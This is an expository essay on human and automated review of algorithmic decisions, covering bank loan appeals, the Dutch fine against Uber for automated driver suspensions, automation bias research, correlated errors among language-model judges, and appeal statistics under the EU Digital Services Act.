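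## When does human review change the outcome?

Suppose Ines completes the form and attaches her payslips, and a loan officer opens her file. To correct the refusal, he needs the authority to approve the loan himself as well as good judgement. If he can only send a recommendation to a department that always follows the score, Ines will still be refused even if he agrees with everything she wrote. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the Dutch data protection authority said in draft guidance in 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software, and must use it when a case calls for it.

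He also needs time. If the bank expects him to close 80 appeals in an eight-hour day, he has six minutes for each. That's enough to see that Ines's estimate of 0.81 is below the threshold of 0.90, but probably not enough to compare her payslips with the supplier's file and phone the hospital. Even with more time, he would need information the software didn't have, because the refusal looks right if his screen shows only the score and the entry "months in current job: 0".

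The reviewing officer should also be independent of the first decision. Software made that decision, so he isn't defending his own judgement, but he may report to the manager who bought the software, or rely on the same supplier's file and repeat its mistake.

Finally, the officer must be able to disagree with the system without being punished for it. If he approves the loan and Ines defaults, the bank records a loss with his name next to it, but if he wrongly upholds the refusal, it records no loss, because Ines never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. An officer who understands this has a reason to confirm most refusals, even if nobody has told him to. The bank could reduce the imbalance by judging him on the evidence he had at the time, and by rechecking some of the refusals he upheld as well as the loans he approved.

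### Uber's automatic suspensions

In a recent case against Uber, a regulator found that no human had been involved. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three of the drivers' complaints: how little Uber told them, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and the way software cut them off from the platform. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over how little it told drivers and €290 million in 2024 over the data transfers, and then ruled on the suspensions.

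Uber's automated driver suspensions took place between 2018 and 2022. Software monitored how drivers drove and how passengers rated them, and temporarily blocked a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters, August 2026) gives two examples of what raised suspicion: taking needless detours to increase the fare, and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, a permanent one.

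In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these suspensions. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while it blocked their accounts, so the suspensions affected them significantly and fell under the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. It fined the company €824,990,000, or about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

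Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies provided for human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never deactivated drivers permanently without human review. The latter claim contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. As evidence that few drivers were affected, Uber said that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud. Human review of the low-rating deactivations would probably have taken Uber very little work, since there was only about one every three days.

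Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. As of 8 October 2026, no court had given a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The two sides disagree partly about when a human has to get involved. A driver who successfully disputes a suspension has already lost several days' income, and Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. The law on this may change, as PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 so that an operator could decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision.

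Review by an Uber employee might not have prevented many wrongful suspensions. An employee who saw only a map of the route and the words "unnecessary detour" would probably have confirmed the suspension. To catch a mistake, he would have had to ask the driver, who could have told him, for example, that the police had closed the road.

### What happens when people check software

People often accept a computer's output when they should question it, a tendency known as automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of doctors' software in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that London police officers checking matches from a live face recognition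 system judged them correct at three times the actual rate.

In Catalonia, prison officials use software called RisCanvi to rate each prisoner's risk of reoffending. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that the officials trust the software too much, because an 18% risk may still be well above average and most of the ratings they accept may be for low-risk prisoners. But RisCanvi's design makes agreement easy, because officials see the software's rating first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording a judgement of their own.

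Agudo and colleagues suspected that it matters whether people see a system's output before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, towards either guilt or innocence, though two were less clear than the rest. A made-up AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. Half the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgement, and the other half judged first.

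Across this experiment and a second one, wrong ratings made people's judgements less accurate, especially if they saw the rating first. The participants had already read enough to know that the AI was wrong. However, they were members of the public judging invented cases. Each participant in the first experiment also saw only one error, and the two correct answers before it may have encouraged them to trust the system.

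Earlier experiments also favour having people make a judgement before they see the algorithm's. Green and Chen asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then gave a final answer were the most accurate, ahead of people who saw the algorithm's estimate first and people who never saw it. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who chose before seeing the AI's answer accepted fewer of its mistakes, although they still accepted some.

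People can also make a decision worse by changing it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. For each teenager, participants received nine facts and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were almost equally accurate, typically missing by 15 to 20 places on a scale of 100. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and 184 could adjust it.

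The adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. Participants were also less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and made smaller changes when they did. Even so, people who could make adjustments were more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41 for the others).

These participants had no way to identify the bad recommendations, because they had only the nine facts the model had used and nobody told them during the experiment how well they were doing. A loan officer would be in the same position if the bank asked him to check Ines's score using only the file it was based on. The experiment gives operators a good reason not to rely on that kind of review, but it is weaker evidence about an officer who also has Ines's payslips.

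Extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision. American judges who receive a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant can also consider the rest of the case and disagree with the score. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often override recommendations for release and keep people in jail. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by software that helps them decide which families to investigate.

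### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green thinks the evidence is bad enough that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. He reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a restriction that an agency can get around by having an employee approve each decision. Fourteen emphasise that officials are free to disagree with the software. The other seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

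The documents in this last group suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green objects that people often overrule software wrongly, and that explanations can make them trust it more even when it is mistaken. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green also argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can do harm by making people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided that the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence.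 A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to do that.

Human oversight also gives a system's operator someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

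Green would instead require agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and to present evidence that any planned human oversight works. They could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved their case. If Ines's bank followed the same approach, it would have to test before launch whether loan officers notice when a false employment record conflicts with a genuine payslip.

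Green accepts that better design is likely to improve human review, but doubts that it will solve the problem. Staff in Allegheny County caught many errors, and people make fewer mistakes when they judge a case before seeing the algorithm's prediction. But agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

That is a serious difficulty for an official who checks every score, but it matters less on appeal. Ines's reviewer has to decide whether her payslips are genuine, correct the zero to 72 months and run the score again, none of which requires him to predict repayment better than the model does. Green objects that review after the event puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't be able to ask for a review, and that reviewers still judge algorithms badly. The first criticism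 applies fully to Ines, while the second applies more to Rui, the hospital porter, because his reviewer must estimate how much a promotion improves his chance of repaying.

Appeals failed to stop robo-debt, which supports Green's worry that human review can give false reassurance. A bank can avoid that mistake by using human review to correct individual refusals without citing the existence of review as proof that its model works.

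### Do people prefer a human reviewer?

People generally say they would rather have an algorithm's decision reviewed by a human than by another algorithm. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that this is because people expect a human to be easier to influence, which would improve their chance of a favourable result. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also valued talking to the reviewer, to influence the decision and to make sure the reviewer understood them.

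This preference for human review doesn't show that humans correct more errors. Ines wants to influence the reviewer with her payslips, which is the purpose of an appeal. But another applicant might hope to influence the reviewer with charm or a sad story, and a reviewer who responds to these will treat similar people differently.

The mere presence of a human doesn't seem to reassure people either. In an experiment on loan decisions with 267 people, *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* found no evidence that human oversight affected how fair they thought the procedure was. Perhaps people care less about a human they never meet than about one they can talk to.

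People's preferences also depend on what the human would do. When Sele and Chugunova let participants choose between recommendations from a model and an equally accurate person, those who couldn't adjust the recommendation chose the model 66% of the time. Yet the vast majority thought a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions. Participants' own adjustments had made the predictions worse, so support for human oversight is weak evidence that it improves decisions.

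### Designing the review

The experiments suggest that Ines's reviewer should make a provisional decision before he sees her score. The bank could show him her application, the payslips and her account of what happened in March, and ask him to record what he would decide and why. He would then see the score and the supplier's file, and explain why if he changed his mind.

An appeal complicates this, because the reviewer knows that the software refused her. The bank could mix in some applications that the software approved, presented in the same way, so that he can't assume every file was a refusal. This would take staff time, but it could also uncover loans that the bank should not have made.

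A second reviewer could catch errors that the first one missed. If each misses 30% of wrongful refusals and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion, or if both trust the supplier's file, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the figure could stay close to 30%. The bank also needs a rule for disagreements. If one vote is enough to approve a loan, the bank will correct more wrongful refusals but also approve more people who shouldn't get a loan. To save money, it could use second reviewers only when the first has upheld a refusal despite new evidence.

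Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks researchers should test this requirement. It might prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing, so a busy officer could confirm a refusal just to avoid the extra work. Requiring written reasons for either decision would remove part of the incentive to agree.

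The bank could also plant test cases among the real appeals. Once it has corrected Ines's refusal, it could change the identifying details and give the original file and payslips to other reviewers. If a reviewer catches the error in 14 of 20 such cases, his detection rate is about 70%, with a standard error of ten percentage points. Twenty cases are enough to identify someone who confirms everything, but not to rank two competent reviewers.

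The test set must also include correct refusals, or a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score. Staff should know that the bank uses planted cases, but not which ones. If several reviewers miss the same error, the bank should first check whether they had enough time and could see the relevant documents. Punishing them straight away would give them another reason to fear making decisions. The bank can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so this method can't show whether reviewers would catch other kinds.

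Monitoring how often reviewers reverse decisions takes little extra work, because the bank already has the data, but the rate is ambiguous. A reviewer who upholds 98% of refusals may not be reading the cases, or the refusals may nearly all be correct. Some official guidance nonetheless treats very frequent agreement with software as a sign that the human isn't really deciding. Green argues that if a system needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the operator should fix it or stop using it. A target for reversals would make matters worse, since staff could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

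Comparing reviewers with one another is more useful, if the bank assigns appeals to them at random. If one officer reverses 2% of several hundred refusals while his colleagues reverse 15%, the difference is too large to be explained by the cases he happened to receive. He might be too strict or they might be too generous, and the bank could use planted cases to find out which.

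## Can automated systems decide appeals?

Software might clear a bank's backlog of appeals by sorting them, summarising each file for a reviewer, drafting a decision for the reviewer to sign, or deciding alone. Ines needs a person or a program to notice that her payslips contradict the supplier's file, and which of them has to notice depends on the arrangement.

### What operators already automate

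The bot on r/pics simply sorted appeals, holding back the unfinished ones. It didn't judge whether a ban was right, yet about 70% of the appeals it handled never reached a moderator. A bank could instead sort appeals by content and send every one that disputes a fact to an officer who can check it. This sorting could still do harm, since an appeal at the bottom of the queue may wait for months.

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, offers an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents and both agree to use it. According to its *AI Arbitrator* page, the software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. A similar step at Ines's bank would have shown her the false zero before anyone relied on it. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award,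 which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't respond to the software's reasoning.

Nevada's employment department uses software to draft decisions for people who have much less choice. When someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes an arrangement in which a Google tool reads the hearing material, checks state law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve. The state doesn't ask claimants for consent. According to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the same publication, the tool is now in use and claimants may not know about it.

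The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state staff. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and referees would have to find them. When the department tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed.

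The closest documented case of software closing appeals alone is YouTube's handling of repeat appeals. According to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*, the company reviews one appeal for each channel it terminates. Anyone who appeals again gets an automatic email that refers to the first rejection. This saves staff from rereading the same complaint, but a creator who has since found new evidence apparently gets the same email.

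### What automation saves, and what it leaves out

Nevada turned to software after the pandemic left it with a huge backlog of unemployment appeals, which has since subsided. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025) that the problem was not simply a lack of staff, because referees need specialist legal knowledge. Delay does harm because people without wages may be waiting for the money they live on.

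The savings are uncertain. Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. But checking the draft can add 10 to 30 minutes, so the simplest cases would take longer than before. The large savings would come from complicated cases, but a referee who spends 30 minutes on a file that used to take hours must be trusting much of the tool's account. The American Arbitration Association reports that its cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these are its own early figures for simple disputes whose parties chose the system.

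Nevada also presents its tool as a way to apply the law more uniformly across cases, in *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a document from NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs. Uniformity helps only if the shared approach is right. The supplier's rule about missing payslips was applied uniformly, and it wrongly listed everyone in the laundry as out of work.

A fully automated appeal also lacks the exchange of arguments that Sarra considers essential to contesting a decision. A language model can write a polite paragraph about each of Ines's points, but the paragraph doesn't prove that her points could have changed the result. The bank would still be legally responsible for the refusal, but no individual would be answerable for it, and no employee could explain why the payslips hadn't counted. In Nevada, the referee who signs at least has a reason to care about the draft because,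 as Sewell pointed out, it may end up in court.

### When the second system repeats the first one's mistake

Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and 300 of them received a wrong decision. A reviewer who misses 10% of the wrong decisions, whatever caused them, corrects 270. Suppose instead that the reviewer is a program that shares some of the original system's blind spots and repeats its mistakes in 60% of those 300 cases. It corrects only 120. The other 180 people receive a second wrong decision that appears to confirm the first.

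A reviewer can also wrongly reverse some of the 700 correct decisions. Suppose the independent reviewer does this in 5% of them, and the program, which tends to agree with the original system, does it in 1%.

| Result of 1,000 appeals | Independent reviewer | Program with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 270 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions left in place | 30 | 180 |
| Correct decisions wrongly reversed | 35 | 7 |
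| Errors remaining | 65 | 187 |

The independent reviewer leaves far fewer errors. The program would still be the better choice if reversing a correct decision did more than about five times as much harm as upholding a wrong one. That might be true of restoring posts that encourage violence, but it seems unlikely for unemployment benefits.

Real language models do make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten "judges", made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. They used a standard approximation to work out how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

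n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Stronger models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions. But they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, but in nearly 5% of cases if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

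Choosing a very different kind of model reduces the overlap but can also reduce accuracy. The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open ones, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves. Using a different type of software doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. None of these tests involved appeals, so they don't show whether 60% is realistic for a bank, but they make it unsafe to assume independence.

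A model might also review its own decisions too leniently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models overrate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves, which is shared error more than favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four well-known studies of models favouring their own answers and attributed about 90% of the measured effect to the judging models' uncertainty. Some bias may remain, though. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judging models with human raters and with unrelated models, and still found that most favoured answers from themselves or their model family. A bank therefore has little to gain from having the same model refuse Ines and review the refusal.

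### How well do language models decide cases?

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, is the most relevant test for benefit appeals. The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance. In 56% of them, they left out one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the right answer was that nobody could decide yet. They gave four AI systems the relevant law and the state's guidance for its adjudicators.

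When the facts were complete, the systems were right 84–90% of the time. When facts were missing, their accuracy averaged 15%, because they usually decided anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Telling the systems to withhold a decision when information was missing improved their accuracy on incomplete cases, but it could make them too cautious. With this instruction, GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones.

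Afane and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into three steps. The software lists everything the law requires, checks each item against the facts, and then reviews the result. It decides only if no important gap remains, and otherwise names the missing facts. With this procedure, Sonnet 4.5 was right 89% of the time on both kinds of case. The researchers had removed the facts cleanly, whereas real files contain vague and conflicting ones, and newer models may need less help. Still, the procedure would suit Ines, because her file doesn't show who has paid her since March, and asking her that would help her more than a fluent refusal.

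*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the entrance exam for Poland's public procurement appeals chamber. It reported that they invented material, cited the law incorrectly and argued weakly, and concluded that the models of the time couldn't replace the chamber's members. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. Applicants with a good legal case might welcome such a reviewer, but those hoping for leniency probably would not.

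Language models are less consistent than Nevada hopes. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from real cases and asked leading models each question repeatedly. The models sometimes named different winners for the same case, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) systematically varied the wording of questions about 138 insurance scenarios and found that the models' interpretations were unstable.

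The order of the arguments can also decide a case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and a larger group of models judged them. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% of trials for the most consistent model judges and 58% for the least consistent one, compared with about 50% if the winner were chosen at random.

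Better advocates also won more often. When the strongest one faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Some of this is desirable, since a reviewer should be open to argument. A model that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, which is how Suttle and Lillis interpret the model that changed its answer in 58% of trials. But Ines shouldn't lose because she wrote her own appeal and someone else used a model that argues better. These were deliberately hard legal questions, and the order experiment had no human judges for comparison. Ines's case depends on a payslip, so eloquence should matter much less.

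### What EU law requires of platforms

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The preamble, in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 58*, also mentions human review where platforms use automation. A platform may therefore use software to sort complaints, summarise them or draft replies.

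The article doesn't specify how closely staff must supervise. An employee who watches a dashboard while software rejects thousands of complaints is supervising in some sense, but software alone has decided each one. The ban on solely automated decisions seems to require more than that. But if a quick click on "approve" satisfies the ban, the rule has the same weakness that Green found in other laws that use the word "solely".

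Outsiders can rarely see whether a person or an automated system decided a complaint, so they judge by how quickly the platform responded. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, submitted 134 complaints to five large platforms in 2024 and 2025. HateAid's *Rights without reach* reports that TikTok answered 76% of the organisation's 2024 complaints in exactly 30 minutes, and that X answered 88% of complaints in less than an hour. HateAid suspects automation, but X has stated that people review every complaint.

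These times are suspicious but don't prove a violation. An interval of exactly 30 minutes suggests that software controls when TikTok sends its answers, but people could still have made the decisions. HateAid also chose its cases by hand and doesn't present them as representative. A regulator could learn much more from the platform's logs, which might show whether anyone opened a complaint and for how long. In January 2026, Pascal Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* how the European Commission checks and enforces the ban.

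YouTube faces similar doubts, although it says on its help pages that a human reviews every appeal, even when software may have made the first decision. In November 2025, creators reported rejections within minutes of appealing, and PPC Land quoted the company's reply that "appeals are manually reviewed". YouTube then re-examined hundreds of complaints and channels and overturned only a handful of terminations. Some of the fast replies may have been automatic answers to repeat appeals, or a person may have looked only briefly. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes channels that were restored only after their owners attracted attention on social media. This suggests that at least some terminations were mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program rejected the appeals.

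### Which safeguards would help?

Using a different model for appeals is the easiest safeguard to adopt and probably the weakest, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It matters more to use different data, such as the salary payments into Ines's account, which the supplier's mistake doesn't affect.

A bank could also let software grant appeals but never reject them. In the example, the program with shared blind spots would reverse 127 decisions, seven of them wrongly, and pass the other 873 appeals to people, including 180 against wrong decisions. If the human reviewers missed 10% of those, they would correct 162, for a total of 282. That is slightly better than people working alone, but it reduces the number of cases they read by only 13%. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, and reviewers would know that the software had not granted any appeal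 in their pile. The bank could hide this by mixing in some appeals that the software would have granted.

Letting software decide only in a person's favour works less well when the decision also affects someone else. According to HateAid, TikTok says that software first checks reports of illegal content against the platform's own rules, and a person reviews the report only if the software finds no violation. This protects the person who made the report, but the software may remove someone's post without any human having looked at it. Even in a benefits case, a wrongful approval can hurt the claimant if the agency later demands the money back.

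Requiring a person to decide every rejection protects applicants better, as long as that person does more than sign a draft. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that Nevada's reviewers could trust the tool too much. A referee could reduce that risk by writing down a provisional decision before reading the software's draft, though this would take some of the time the state hopes to save.

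Automatic approvals also encourage people to learn what the software will approve, including how to word an appeal. The bank could limit automatic approvals to appeals based on facts that it can check against a source the applicant doesn't control. If Ines's payslips matched the salary payments in her account, and the corrected record put her above 0.90, software could approve the loan that day. If they didn't match, a loan officer would need to call her or the hospital.

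## How well do appeals work on online platforms?

Disputes with online platforms are usually about whether a post broke the platform's own rules, which a document rarely settles in the way that Ines's payslip can prove her bank wrong. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU were made to enforce their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). To protect users against mistakes, the Digital Services Act gives them a statement of reasons, an internal complaint process and access to an independent dispute body.

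### One photograph, three layers

A Czech photographer posted an artistic nude on Facebook with both nipples blurred, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. Facebook removed it anyway. Facebook should have explained the removal in its statement of reasons, though many of the statements Brandes read gave no real reason. The photographer could ask Facebook to reconsider by filing an internal complaint.

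The third layer consists of independent bodies outside the platform, which national regulators certify to settle disputes. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists expertise and financial independence among the conditions for certification. These bodies' decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith.

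In December 2025 the photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin. According to its *Transparency Report*, the centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own policies. Its reviewers decided that Meta should not have removed the photo and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer asked for help.

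People can use the same route when they report somebody else's post and the platform leaves it up. If they win, the platform is supposed to take the post down, so a successful appeal becomes a decision against the person who posted it.

### Complaints to the platform

Platforms themselves make nearly all the corrections that users get on appeal. Over two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, or roughly 225,000 a day, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them (about 30%). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, or about ten a day, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

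HateAid's study shows how differently platforms can treat complaints about posts they have left up. The organisation campaigns for stricter enforcement of the law, so it is not neutral. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 posts that its lawyers considered very likely to be illegal. The platforms removed 44% of them after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Internal complaints succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 but 7.2% in 2025. The table shows the share of posts that four platforms removed after a report or a complaint.

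| Platform | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |

X, the fifth platform, removed 74% over the whole period. If HateAid spread its reports evenly, it sent each platform only about 30 a year, so TikTok's improvement could come down to four posts. The fall at Facebook is harder to dismiss. It followed a change in January 2025, when Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content. That change should not have affected illegal posts, but HateAid gives examples of similar insults and threats that Facebook removed in 2024 and left up in 2025. (The study is careless in places. It puts the success rate of complaints to Facebook in 2025 at 6% in one passage and at zero in another.)

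Some users never reached the complaint stage. YouTube sent no decision on 48% of HateAid's reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and it offered no internal complaint process for reported comments. TikTok's acknowledgements had no reference number, so someone who had reported several posts could not tell which one an answer was about. On Facebook, reporting a threat as a breach of the platform's rules took five clicks, while reporting it as illegal took at least 15. According to HateAid, platforms owe an acknowledgement, a prompt decision and information about remedies only to people who report content as illegal, so users who take the shorter route can lose these protections.

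On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Within four months, Meta must shorten the route to its tool for reporting illegal content so that users can reach it in two clicks. This should produce more reports, but it won't make Meta's reviewers any more likely to agree with them.

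### Winning without a review

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its remit and came with enough information. It issued decisions in 10,285 disputes, after 65 days on average. Its reviewers saw the content in 2,907 of these disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those, or 59%.

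The other 7,378 were default decisions. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour without judging whether the platform was right. Reviewers can often follow the user's link instead if the post is still online, but not if the post was deleted or the account suspended, so defaults are much more common in those cases. The table gives approximate figures for the main types of dispute. The number of defaults for suspended accounts is what remains after subtracting the others.

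| Type of dispute | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported content left up | 2,160 | 63% | 1,100 |
| Content removed | 590 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The overturn rate is 59% among reviewed cases and rises to 88% if the defaults count as overturned decisions. But nobody knows how many users in the default cases were right. If the platforms had been right in all of them, the rate would be 17%. Assuming that reviewers would have overturned the default cases at the same rate as reviewed cases of the same type gives a middle estimate of about 46%. This is below 59% because most defaults were suspensions, which reviewers seldom overturned. The estimate could be far off, since the platforms chose which files to send and may have held back their weaker ones.

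The 59% also mostly reflects appeals by people who wanted someone else's post removed, which account for nearly four in five of the decisions that reviewers overturned. The Commission's announcement describes dispute bodies as restoring content and accounts, but at the largest body with available figures, most of the successful appeals sought removal.

Overturn rates varied less between platforms than between these categories. Reviewers overturned 55% of Facebook's removals, 49% of TikTok's and 47% of Instagram's. For decisions to leave content up, the rates ranged from 53% at YouTube to 71% at Instagram.

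People who had lost their accounts fared worst. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, over 4,600 of them on Facebook or Instagram. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of these. Reviewers need to see the content to judge a suspension, as they could in one case where TikTok cooperated. A Dutch user had lost an account for promoting violence, and TikTok sent the post, which praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The reviewers upheld the suspension. If TikTok hadn't sent the post, the user would have won by default, but TikTok would have had little reason to restore the account.

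Some platforms told the centre they couldn't find the content, although users had supplied the details that platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. Others sent only the text of the user's profile, or argued that the law doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The claim that content couldn't be found is at least plausible for some companies. Eder, Russo and colleagues observe in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to follow a moderation decision through their separate internal systems. Only the platform can fix this problem with its decision records.

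In October 2025, a YouTube spokesperson told reporters that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data (Black Belt News Network). YouTube and the centre have since agreed on terms for sharing data, and YouTube has sent its first files. But the centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says that Google, YouTube's owner, supplied two of the more than 850 items requested between October 2025 and September 2026. Some of those requests may have come before the agreement, but privacy no longer seems enough to explain such a large gap.

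In that more recent year, the centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. This figure excludes defaults, so it is not directly comparable with the one in the centre's first report in 2025, which included them. Tech Policy Press (2025) noted that more than three-quarters of decisions in that first report went against platforms.

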